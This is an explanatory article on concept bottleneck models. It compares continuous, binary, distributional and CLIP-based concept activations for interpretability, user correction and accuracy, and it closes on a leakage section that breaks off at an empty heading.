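# Continuous, discrete and distributional concept activations in interpretable models: what each lets a user inspect and correct, and what it costs in accuracy

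## What is a concept activation, and what forms can it take?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates which concepts, meaning properties with human names, are present in an input, and then predicts a label from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red wing" and "curved beak", and the label is the species. A concept activation is the value the model records for one concept. It can be a number on a scale, a yes or no, a probability distribution or a vector. The choice affects what a person can inspect and correct in the model, and how often the label is right.

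*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" (CBM). Researchers had built models of this kind to recognise faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks that predict the label directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert such a network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for every unit that disagrees with the annotated concept. The network up to that layer is the concept predictor, *g*, and the rest is the label predictor, *f*, so the prediction for an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

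Koh and colleagues' *g* turns the pixels of a knee x-ray into ten numbers, one for each clinical sign, such as bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone or narrowing of the joint space. Their *f* computes a severity grade from those ten numbers alone. For a bird photograph, *g* produces 112 numbers and *f* uses them to pick one of 200 species.

Because everything passes through the concepts, a person can correct them before the model makes its final prediction. Suppose a radiologist sees a high activation for a bone spur, checks the x-ray, and decides that the bright patch is an artefact. She can intervene by replacing that activation with the value for "no spur", leaving the other nine alone, and running *f* again to get a new grade. This replacement is called an intervention. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) give the example of a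 photograph of a yellow warbler. The user notices that the model has missed the concept "yellow primary color" and sets it to 1, which raises the probability of the right species.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues point out that the concept need not cause the label. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

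### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes. In the formulas below, *c* stands for the annotated concepts and *y* for the true label. The label loss, *L*<sub>Y</sub>, measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. The concept loss, *L*<sub>C</sub>, measures the same gap for each concept, summed over all concepts. Training minimises each loss over the whole training set.

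- Independent training fits *g* by minimising *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) and, separately, fits *f* by minimising *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*c*), *y*). The label predictor learns from true concepts, although in use it has to work with *g*'s estimates.
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, freezes it, and then minimises *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*). The label predictor learns from the estimates, errors included.
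- Joint training fits both at once by minimising *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*).

The weight λ sets how much joint training counts errors in predicting the concepts. Joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts as λ shrinks towards zero, and sequential training as λ grows very large. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

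The training regime affects what an activation encodes. Under joint training, the label loss also adjusts *g*, so a unit named "red wing" can drift towards encoding whatever helps identify the species. Such extra information, which the concept's true value does not contain, is called leakage. Independent training prevents *f* from learning to use leakage, but when the model is used, *f* receives estimates that differ from the clean values it was trained on.

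### When the concepts are enough

If a label predictor sees only true concept values, its accuracy is limited by how much information those values hold about the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier whose concept list lacks "scales", which will struggle to identify reptiles however well it predicts everything else. A concept set is complete when it holds all the information about the label that the input holds, which means that I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is close to zero.

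*I* is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The vertical bar means "once *C* is known", so I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is how much the image further reduces uncertainty about the label once the true value of every concept is known.

Suppose a model must identify which of 200 equally common species a photograph shows. This takes about 7.6 bits of information, where one bit settles one even yes-or-no question. If the concepts narrow every photograph down to two look-alike species, and the full image settles which of the two it is, then the concepts supply about 6.6 bits and the image supplies the remaining bit. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how complete a set of concepts is by dividing the information the concepts give about the label by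 the information the concepts and input give together. The score here is about 0.87, and a complete set scores 1.

"Completeness" also has an older sense. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it as a measure of how well a set of concepts explains an existing network's predictions. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, call this "model completeness". Concepts can reproduce a mediocre model's outputs perfectly and still miss much of the information in the image about the true label. The relevant sense for CBMs is completeness about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets usually lack it, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need.

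### One concept in six forms

Suppose a concept predictor's raw score for "red wing" on one photograph is 0.85. A designer can record the concept in any of the following ways.

| Form | Value for "red wing" | Where it comes from | What the label predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.85 | The raw score, which can be any real number; 0 means even odds | 0.85 |
| Probability | 0.70 | The sigmoid function of the logit, 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.85</sup>) | 0.70 |
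| Binary value | 1 | The probability, rounded | 1 |
| Category | "Red", out of red, brown, black and so on | The most probable of several wing colours | One colour |
| Distribution | A score centred on 0.85 with a stated spread | A concept predictor that outputs a centre and a width | Values drawn from the distribution, or its mean |
| Vector with a score | 0.70, with a list of further numbers behind it | A concept predictor that outputs the list, from which the model computes the score | The list |

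The first three rows are closely related. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two versions of a model that differ only in the last step. The soft version passes on the sigmoid of the logit, and the hard version rounds it first. Other methods let the user choose the form late in the process. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects a small set of concepts, runs with either binary or continuous activations. The continuous version needed fewer concepts on every dataset, while the binary version suits systems that combine concepts with symbolic rules.

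Distributional activations vary more in form. Vandenhirtz and colleagues place a single joint normal distribution over the logits of all concepts. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, run several concept predictors and report the range of their outputs, so a user sees "between 0.6 and 0.8" where an ordinary CBM would display 0.7. A single 0.7 can mean that the model was trained on too few similar cases or that the input is ambiguous, and a user cannot tell which from the number alone.

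### What the screen shows and what the label predictor receives

A user who sees "red wing: 0.70" cannot tell from the number alone how the model uses it. A soft CBM passes 0.70 directly to *f*. A hard CBM uses 0.70 as the probability that the concept is present. It gives *f* either a 1 or a 0 for the concept and averages the resulting predictions with weights 0.70 and 0.30 (marginalisation).

The same concept activation can give different label probabilities, depending on how the label predictor uses it. Suppose a predictor has one concept, whether the wing is red, and gives "cardinal" a probability of σ(8*c* − 4), where *c* is the concept's value and σ is the sigmoid function. The probability is 0.98 when the wing is red (*c* = 1) and 0.02 when it is not (*c* = 0). If the user sees an activation of 0.70, the probability is 0.83 when the predictor uses 0.70 directly, 0.69 when it averages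 the two predictions with weights 0.70 and 0.30, and 0.98 when it first rounds 0.70 up to 1.

For this reason the literature tends to sort CBMs by the input to *f*. Havasi and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish soft from hard models, as does Park (2026) in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga offers a more general scheme in which *g* produces a representation of each concept, *f* takes that representation as input, and a separate scoring function converts it into the number that the user sees. In the simplest CBM, the representation is one probability and the scoring function leaves it unchanged, so the user sees the same number that *f* receives. When the representation is a vector (a concept embedding), *f* receives the vector and the user sees only the score computed from it.

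In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on only the displayed scores of a concept embedding model. The full model identified bird species with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the classifier. When they trained the model on concept labels specific to each photograph, its accuracy was 67.5% and the classifier's was 52.2%. A user who inspected every displayed score would therefore still miss some of the information the model uses to make its prediction.

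The display can also show more than the classifier uses. Mukherjee and colleagues display an interval, but their classifier predicts the label from the mean of the estimates. A wide interval means that the concept predictors disagree, which is a reason to collect more data. A separate output estimates how ambiguous the input is, and a high value sends the case to a human reviewer. Even when the display and the classifier use the same number, that number may encode more than the concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that standard training requires each representation to contain its concept but does not limit what else it contains. A proper description of a form of activation therefore states both what the user sees and what *f* takes as input.

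### The labels behind the activations

The form of the training labels does not determine the form of the activation. An annotator may mark a concept as present or absent, choose one category from several, give a grade on an ordered scale, or state a degree of confidence. Koh and colleagues' knee labels are ordered grades, but the model trained on them predicts real numbers. Their bird labels are yes or no, and their sequential and joint models pass logits to *f*. Before training, designers commonly split a concept with *k* categories into *k* yes-or-no concepts ("wing is red", "wing is brown").

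Uncertain labels are harder to handle. In the standard bird dataset, annotators marked their answers as "Guessing", "Probably" or "Definitely", with one mark for a whole group of options. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that a single mark doesn't show which options the annotator was unsure about. Someone who is "probably" right about a beak may be unsure whether it is "dagger" or "pointed" but certain that it is not "rounded". They asked 89 people to spread percentages over the options instead, and collected 4,984 such answers in a dataset called CUB-S. Users can express uncertainty in a similar way when they intervene, for example by entering 0.7 instead of 1 when they cannot see the tail properly.

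### Three tests and two datasets

We can compare the forms of concept activation by what a user can inspect, what a user can correct, and how accurately the model predicts the label. For inspection, researchers usually report concept accuracy, the share of concepts the model predicts correctly, though this does not establish that the label depends on the displayed values. For correction, they usually report intervenability, which is how much label accuracy rises as more concepts are set to their true values. Label accuracy is the share of labels the model predicts correctly or, for graded labels, the typical size of the error.

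Most of the evidence on the original CBMs comes from two datasets. One is a set of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The label is a severity grade with four levels. They kept ten of 18 clinical signs as concepts, dropping those absent from at least 95% of the training data. Radiologists graded the signs knee by knee, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept values. However, the radiologists did not assess most of the signs for patients who never reached a threshold grade in either knee, and the dataset as used records those signs as zero.

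CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is the usual test set for CBMs. Each photograph has labels for 312 attributes from one crowdworker, who was typically not a bird expert. Because one worker might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown, Koh and colleagues smoothed the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, and most later work has used this version.

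The vote removes noise, but the resulting labels may not match what a photograph shows. A bird whose tail is out of view is still labelled with its species' tail concepts, and a female may be labelled with the male's colours. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the per-photograph annotations in only about 82% of cases. The figure is about 84% for annotations marked as definite, so annotator uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. Because each species has its own fixed combination of concepts, a model that recognises the species by any means can predict all 112 labels correctly without detecting the individual concepts in the photograph. The ordinary CBM in their audit scored 94.8% on concepts under species-level labels and 80.2% under per-photograph labels.

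Completeness also depends on which labels are used. The species-level concepts are complete in principle, since the 112 values together identify the species. But when Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the concepts annotated for each photograph, the best classifier identified 37.5% of species correctly, against more than 70% for widely used CBMs that work from the images. They treat the 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the annotations contain errors and an image can show degrees of a property that a yes or no cannot record. Even so, the gap is too wide to attribute a CBM's accuracy on CUB to its named concepts without further checks.

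## What does a real-valued activation tell a user, and how is it corrected?

A user has to know which scale an activation is on before interpreting or correcting it. Suppose a screen shows "bone spur: 2.0" beside a knee x-ray. If the number is a logit, it means odds of about seven to one that a spur is present. If it is a radiologist's grade, it describes the spur's size. If it is a standardised similarity score, the x-ray scored two standard deviations above the average training image, but it may not show a spur.

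### Logits

A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. A wing with twice the logit is neither twice as red nor twice as likely to be red. Doubling a logit squares the odds, so a logit of 2 means about 7.4 to 1 (0.88) and a logit of 4 means about 55 to 1 (0.98).

A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so a user who wants to mark a concept as present must choose a finite logit instead. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues based this choice on the logits each concept received across the training set. They set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of those values to mark it as present, and to the 5th to mark it as absent. If the 95th percentile for "red wing" were 3, marking it as present would mean entering a probability of about 0.95.

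The meaning of the percentile depends on how common the concept is. The average concept in the bird data is present in about one photograph in ten. If the concept predictor ranks the photographs well, the top tenth of the logits for such a concept belongs to birds that have it, and the 95th percentile is a typical value among them. The rarest concepts are present in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. For those, the 95th percentile falls near the boundary between birds with the concept and birds without it, so the value used for "present" is lower than the logit the model gives to most birds that have the concept.

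### Probabilities

Probabilities are easier to correct because 0 means the concept is absent and 1 means it is present. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, gives the example of a detector that wrongly finds dots on unmarked skin, which the user corrects by setting the value to 0. If the probabilities are accurate, a concept at 0.8 is twice as likely to be present as one at 0.4, but that doesn't mean there is twice as much of it.

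Accurate here means calibrated. For example, about 70% of photographs with an activation near 0.70 should have the concept. Anyone with labelled test images can check this by counting. High concept accuracy does not guarantee calibration, because accuracy depends only on whether each activation falls on the correct side of 0.5.

Because most concepts are absent from most photographs, Koh and colleagues gave the rarer positive labels more weight in the concept loss, by a factor of about nine on average. With a weight of nine, the loss is lowest when the predicted odds are nine times the true odds, so a concept displayed at 0.70 is present in only about 21% of the photographs with that value. Subtracting 2.2 (the natural logarithm of nine) from the logit would undo this, but under joint training the label loss also changes the values, and no fixed correction removes that effect. Because CUB's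 concept labels are assigned by species, a calibrated value for "red wings" is the probability that the bird's species has red wings, whether or not the photograph shows them.

Koh and colleagues compared logits with probabilities. In the table, the bird error is the share of photographs the model assigns to the wrong species. The knee error is the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical gap between predicted and true severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

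| Model | What the label predictor learns from, on birds | Bird error | Knee error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True yes-or-no values | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Logits | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint | Logits | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Joint, with sigmoid | Probabilities | 0.224 | Not tested |
| Standard network | No concepts | 0.175 | 0.441 |

On birds, the joint model fed by logits came closest to the standard network's accuracy, but corrections did not improve it. The version fed by probabilities made more errors before correction but responded better to corrections. Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. It turns logits of 4 and 8 into 0.98 and 0.9997, so a linear label predictor gives nearly the same output for both. They blame the logit models' weak response partly on the arbitrary percentiles. The independent model responded better than the sequential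 and joint ones, as one would expect, because its label predictor was trained on the same true values that a correction supplies.

In these tests, a program made the corrections instead of a human expert. It corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set "red", "black" and every other colour at once, and it picked the groups in random order. Large gains came only after several groups had been corrected. The program also made none of the mistakes that a person would sometimes make in judging a bird.

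The standard network lost its lead on birds when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network's error was 0.627, against 0.482 for the joint model. Each concept belongs to several species and so appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for predicting the concept.

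### Grades and measurements

Some concepts vary in degree. The space in a knee joint can be slightly narrow or almost gone, but a yes-or-no value for "narrowing" would be 1 for both knees, which loses the difference a model needs to predict severity. For size, severity and degree, a real number is the right description of the concept itself, not only of the model's confidence in it.

The arithmetic a user can do with such a number depends on its scale. A gap in millimetres has a true zero and equal steps, so 4 mm is twice 2 mm, and the user can correct the value by typing in her measurement. A radiologist's grade only ranks knees by severity, so grade 2 is worse than grade 1 but not necessarily twice as bad.

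Koh and colleagues' knee models predict each sign's grade on a standardised scale, calculated by subtracting the sign's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. On this scale, 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation worse than average. If the grades for one kind of spur average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.75, grade 2 becomes 2.0 and grade 0 becomes −0.67. A user who typed 0 to remove the spur would instead set its grade to the average, 0.5. The interface should accept the ordinary grade and convert it.

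Radiologists had recorded some knee grades as 1.2 or 1.4 to track one patient's progression over time, so a 1.2 in one patient is not worse than a 1.0 in another. Koh and colleagues therefore cut off the decimals before training. The model still predicts decimals, but they have a different meaning, because training on squared error pushes each prediction towards the average of the grades that similar knees received. A prediction of 1.5 may mean that the knee is equally likely to be a 1 or a 2. The model gives no probability to calibrate, but anyone with graded x-rays can check whether knees with a predicted grade of 1.5 have an average grade of 1.5.

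Corrections worked well on this scale. Koh and colleagues replaced predicted grades with the radiologists' own, starting with the sign whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit also depended on how the model was trained and designed. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when given the radiologists' grades. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was linear instead of a small neural network, although the two were similarly accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

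For many concepts, it is unclear whether a real-valued activation is an amount or a probability, and a CBM trained on yes-or-no labels uses one number for both. A rust-coloured wing in good light and a red wing in deep shade might both receive 0.5 for "red wing". That may be a fair description of the rust-coloured wing, which the user should leave alone, but the right value for the red wing is 1.

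### Similarity scores

Logits, probabilities and grades all require training images with concept labels. Many recent CBMs avoid the need for these labels by using CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images paired with text. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and a phrase such as "a red wing" into another of the same length. The similarity score measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

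A score of 1 would mean that the image and phrase embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 that they are perpendicular, but these values don't mean that a concept is present or absent. CLIP is trained to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, with no fixed threshold for a match, so a score of 0.24 may be high for one phrase and low for another. Designers therefore rescale the scores, and the meaning of the resulting numbers depends on the method.

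Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask the language model GPT-3 for a list of concepts and compute CLIP's score for every concept on every training image. They train one unit per concept so that its activations rise and fall across the images as CLIP's scores do. The training target does not depend on the absolute level of the scores, so they then standardise each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, rescale each concept's CLIP scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest 1.

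Two other methods compute activations from the image's embedding. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, find a direction for each concept in a trained network's embedding space, using either labelled example images or CLIP's embedding of the concept's name. They then measure how far each image's embedding lies along that direction. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, rebuild the image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings and use the weights as activations.

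| Activation | What 0 means | What 1 means | What to enter for "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP score | Perpendicular directions | Identical directions | No fixed value |
| Standardised (Oikarinen and colleagues) | The training average | One standard deviation above it | Depends on how common the concept is |
| Stretched to 0–1 (Kazmierczak and colleagues) | The lowest training score | The highest training score | 1, if the top-scoring image really shows the concept |
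| Position along a direction (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Perpendicular to the concept's direction | Depends on the length of the concept vector | No fixed value |
| Weight in a sum (Gong and colleagues) | The sum does not use the concept | One full copy of the concept's embedding | No fixed value |

After standardisation, the value that means "present" depends on how common the concept is, even for a perfect detector. Suppose the detector's score takes one value when a concept is present and another when it is absent. If half the training images have the concept, standardising makes these values +1 and −1. If a tenth have it, they become +3 and −0.33, and if one in a hundred has it, about +10 and −0.1. So 0 is close to "absent" for a rare concept, but halfway between "present" and "absent" for one that half the images have.

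This explains why switching a rare concept off tends to work. Oikarinen and colleagues show a photograph that their model took for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because "a hat" had an activation of 2.70. Setting it to 0 corrected the prediction to "strainer". Few images in a general collection contain hats, so the average activation, 0, reasonably approximates the absence of a hat. Oikarinen and colleagues give no equivalent value for switching a concept on.

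Negative values are harder to read. Oikarinen and colleagues mark them with "NOT", so a below-average score for "a rosy breast" appears as "NOT a rosy breast". Shi, Yan and colleagues point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that it is often unclear whether a negative activation means the opposite of a concept or merely its absence. Their model sets all negative values to zero before computing the label.

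Because users have no agreed value to enter for a real-valued activation, some researchers derive the edit from data. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a "lazy intervention" for datasets without concept labels. For each class, it subtracts the average concept scores of misclassified images from those of correctly classified ones, then adds the difference to the scores of every misclassified image. The shift depends on the true class, so someone using the model to find out the class cannot apply it.

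Others edit the model instead of the activation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues remove or reduce a concept's influence on every prediction, and Kazmierczak and colleagues delete a misleading concept by setting all its weights to zero. These edits don't need an "on" value, but a user can't use them to tell the model that a particular bird has a red wing. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the post-hoc and label-free work either had not tested interventions thoroughly or had focused on global edits like these.

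### Do similarity scores track the concepts they name?

None of these scores is a probability, so calibration is meaningless until someone labels images and measures how often the concept is present at each score. The labels can also be used for a simpler test of whether images with the concept score higher than images without it.

CLIP often fails that test when an absent concept fits the scene. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a concept's average score in images of a class that show it, images of the same class that do not, and images of a class that never has it. It found high scores for concepts that were not in the picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues give the example of "tail", which scores highly on close-ups of cats' faces because the scores for hair, muzzle and tail rise and fall together. A user can infer from a high "tail"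 score on such a photograph that it shows a cat, but not that the tail is visible.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared automatic concept labels with human annotations. On CUB, CLIP had a precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) of 0.53 and a recall (the share of true labels that the method finds) of 0.58. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions and gives yes-or-no answers, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On photographs of celebrities, the two were about equally poor, with precision below 0.6. On computer-drawn shapes, CLIP fell to about 0.3 on both measures.

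Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs with each source of labels, using the same concept list for all. On the celebrity photographs, the label-free model predicted the label slightly better than a CBM trained on human annotations, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99 against 0.95. But its concept predictions were far worse, with an AUC of 0.41 against 0.75. AUC is normally the chance that an image with the concept scores above one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. On CUB, the two models' label F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.69, while concept AUC was 0.25 against 0.91. The label-free model's AUCs are oddly low if taken literally, since both are below chance, so the ranking of the models is safer evidence than the exact values.

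Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model can predict labels well from badly named scores because the scores together may preserve most of the original embedding. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If the embeddings vary in only *m* independent directions, *m* random weighted sums are generally enough to reconstruct them, so a label predictor can classify as the original network did. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks using the same number of random sums.

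Schmalwasser and colleagues tested what the named scores contained, using synthetic images of single objects whose shape, colour and texture they knew. They attached two label predictors to each bottleneck. One was trained on the bottleneck's own scores. The other applied the correct rule from true concepts to the 36 classes, so it could succeed only if the scores matched the concepts they were named after. A label-free model built with CLIP got 99% of labels right with the first predictor and 54% with the second, and its concept accuracy was 56%. A post-hoc model that had learned its concepts from a visually different set of images got 100% right with the first predictor and 21% with the second.

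Inaccurate labels are not enough to cause this. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly corrupted 25% of the true concept labels and trained the same kind of label-free model on them, concept accuracy was 98%, because random mistakes largely cancel out in training. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out, so if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns to give water a high "boat" score.

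These synthetic shapes are unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary images. Shi and colleagues tested 60 concepts from their own model on bird photographs, using GPT-4o to judge whether the images matched the concepts' names. The images with the highest activations matched in 67% of cases, compared with 31% for randomly chosen images. The activations therefore carried information about the named concepts, but for a third of the concepts even the highest activations came from images that did not fit the name.

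## What else does a real-valued activation carry?

A concept activation can correctly indicate whether its concept is present and also carry information about the label or other concepts. This extra information is called leakage. Real-valued activations can carry a lot of leakage because small differences in value can encode it. For example, a user would read both 0.92 and 0.88 as "present", but a label predictor can use the difference between them.

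### Cats, dogs, fur and tails

Suppose a CBM has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) discusses this pair as a clear case of concepts that cannot do the job, since both animals have both. Imagine that the concept predictor gives every cat and every dog these activations:

| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Prediction |
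|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 | Dog |

Concept accuracy is 100%, because every activation is on the correct side of 0.5. Label accuracy is also 100% if the label predictor subtracts "tail" from "fur" and predicts "cat" when the result is positive. A user who sees "fur 0.88, tail 0.92" learns that the animal has fur and a tail, but not why the model classified it as a dog.

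The user sees that the dog has fur, so she changes its "fur" activation from 0.88 to 1. The difference becomes 1 − 0.92 = +0.08, and the model classifies the dog as a cat. The same correction makes it misclassify every dog. It still classifies cats correctly, since 1 − 0.88 = +0.12, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If she also sets "tail" to 1, which is true of both animals, the difference is 0 for both and the model can only guess, because the two corrections have erased the only information that separated cats from dogs.

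The model's accuracy before the corrections was real, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage where the concept list is incomplete.

### Does it help to keep the label out of training?

Joint training directly encourages the concept predictor to leak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee x-rays. They trained CBMs with only one clinical sign in the bottleneck and compared each with a label predictor that received the radiologists' true grade for that sign. The table gives the error (RMSE) in predicted severity.

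| Model | Error with one sign (lowest to highest of ten) | Error with all ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| True grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With only one sign, predicting from the true grade gave an error of 0.80, while the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten signs. The joint model's single activation must therefore have carried much more information than that sign's grade. The independent and sequential models performed about as well as the true grades allowed, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only way to make a CBM work as intended.

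Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept predictor never sees the label. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. They trained the concept predictor, froze it, then trained a label predictor to classify the digits as odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the true concept values would allow only 50% accuracy, but the real-valued activations gave 69%.

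### Distance from the boundary

Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the extra information to what a probability measures. A concept predictor divides the space of possible images with a boundary and predicts "yes" for images on one side. Its probability depends on how far an image lies from that boundary, so it also records the image's position along one direction in that space. Rounding the probability to "yes" or "no" discards most of this information, but a soft CBM passes it to the label predictor.

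In the digit experiment, the "is 4" and "is 5" activations had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main axis along which the images varied. Position on that axis alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same mechanism as a projection, in which the concept predictor maps the data into fewer dimensions and preserves some of the data's structure.

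Real-valued activations can carry information about the label even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and treated each boundary as a concept. The real-valued activations predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59% accuracy for one concept, 83% for ten and 92% for a hundred. A network given the pixels reached 99%. The yes-or-no values of the same hundred concepts gave 78%, so they also leak information about the label, though less than the real-valued activations do.

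How much extra information the activations carry also depends on the final layer of the concept predictor. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested data points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model with unbounded outputs reached 95.9%, although it identified the concept correctly only 87.0% of the time. Adding a sigmoid, which squeezes distant points together, lowered label accuracy to 89.5%. Neither model's label accuracy is good evidence of how well the concepts explain the label.

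Leakage is more severe when joint training meets an incomplete concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. They gave a CBM only two concepts, whether the first number was positive and whether the second was. These concepts determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third number, so a prediction from the concepts alone is no better than chance. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%, and the best AUC is 0.875. A network trained on the true concept values achieved exactly that, while the joint CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

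The two named activations also carried the missing information. Each predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. Adding a spare unit to the bottleneck did not reliably separate out this information, since the unit's AUC for the missing concept varied widely from run to run. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried a method that removes correlations between activations, but uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other.

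### When is leakage worst?

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, varied the conditions one at a time. Their example of the danger is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record, so the model may encode signs of spread in an activation named "tumour grade". A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the information about spread that the model uses.

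Leakage rose when training gave the concepts little weight (a small λ). It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the label depended on the concepts in a way that a linear label predictor could not represent. When the label predictor is linear, the concept predictor compensates by encoding the missing combinations in the activations, so a simple, readable label predictor can make the activations harder to interpret.

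Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a floor above zero, which was higher for logits than for probabilities on every dataset. With very large values of λ, the model sometimes failed to learn the label at all. Parisini and colleagues recommend a form of activation no richer than the concept, which makes logits a poor choice for a yes-or-no concept but a reasonable one for a concept that varies continuously.

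### What does the concept predictor look at?

If the "wing pattern" activation carries information about the whole bird, the concept predictor may be using pixels from the whole bird. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. In photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both independent and joint models, so keeping the class label out of the concept predictor's training did not prevent it.

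CUB's species-level labels partly explain this, since training on them does not favor the wing over any other clue to the species. Margeloiu and colleagues also caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. The maps are weaker evidence than the knee experiment, where the errors themselves show that the activation held more than the concept.

They made a similar comparison for the label predictor, measuring how closely the concepts' contributions to each prediction matched those in a model that received true concepts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. A user who reads off the most influential concepts in a joint model may therefore get a ranking that has little to do with how the concepts actually determine the species.

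### How to measure leakage

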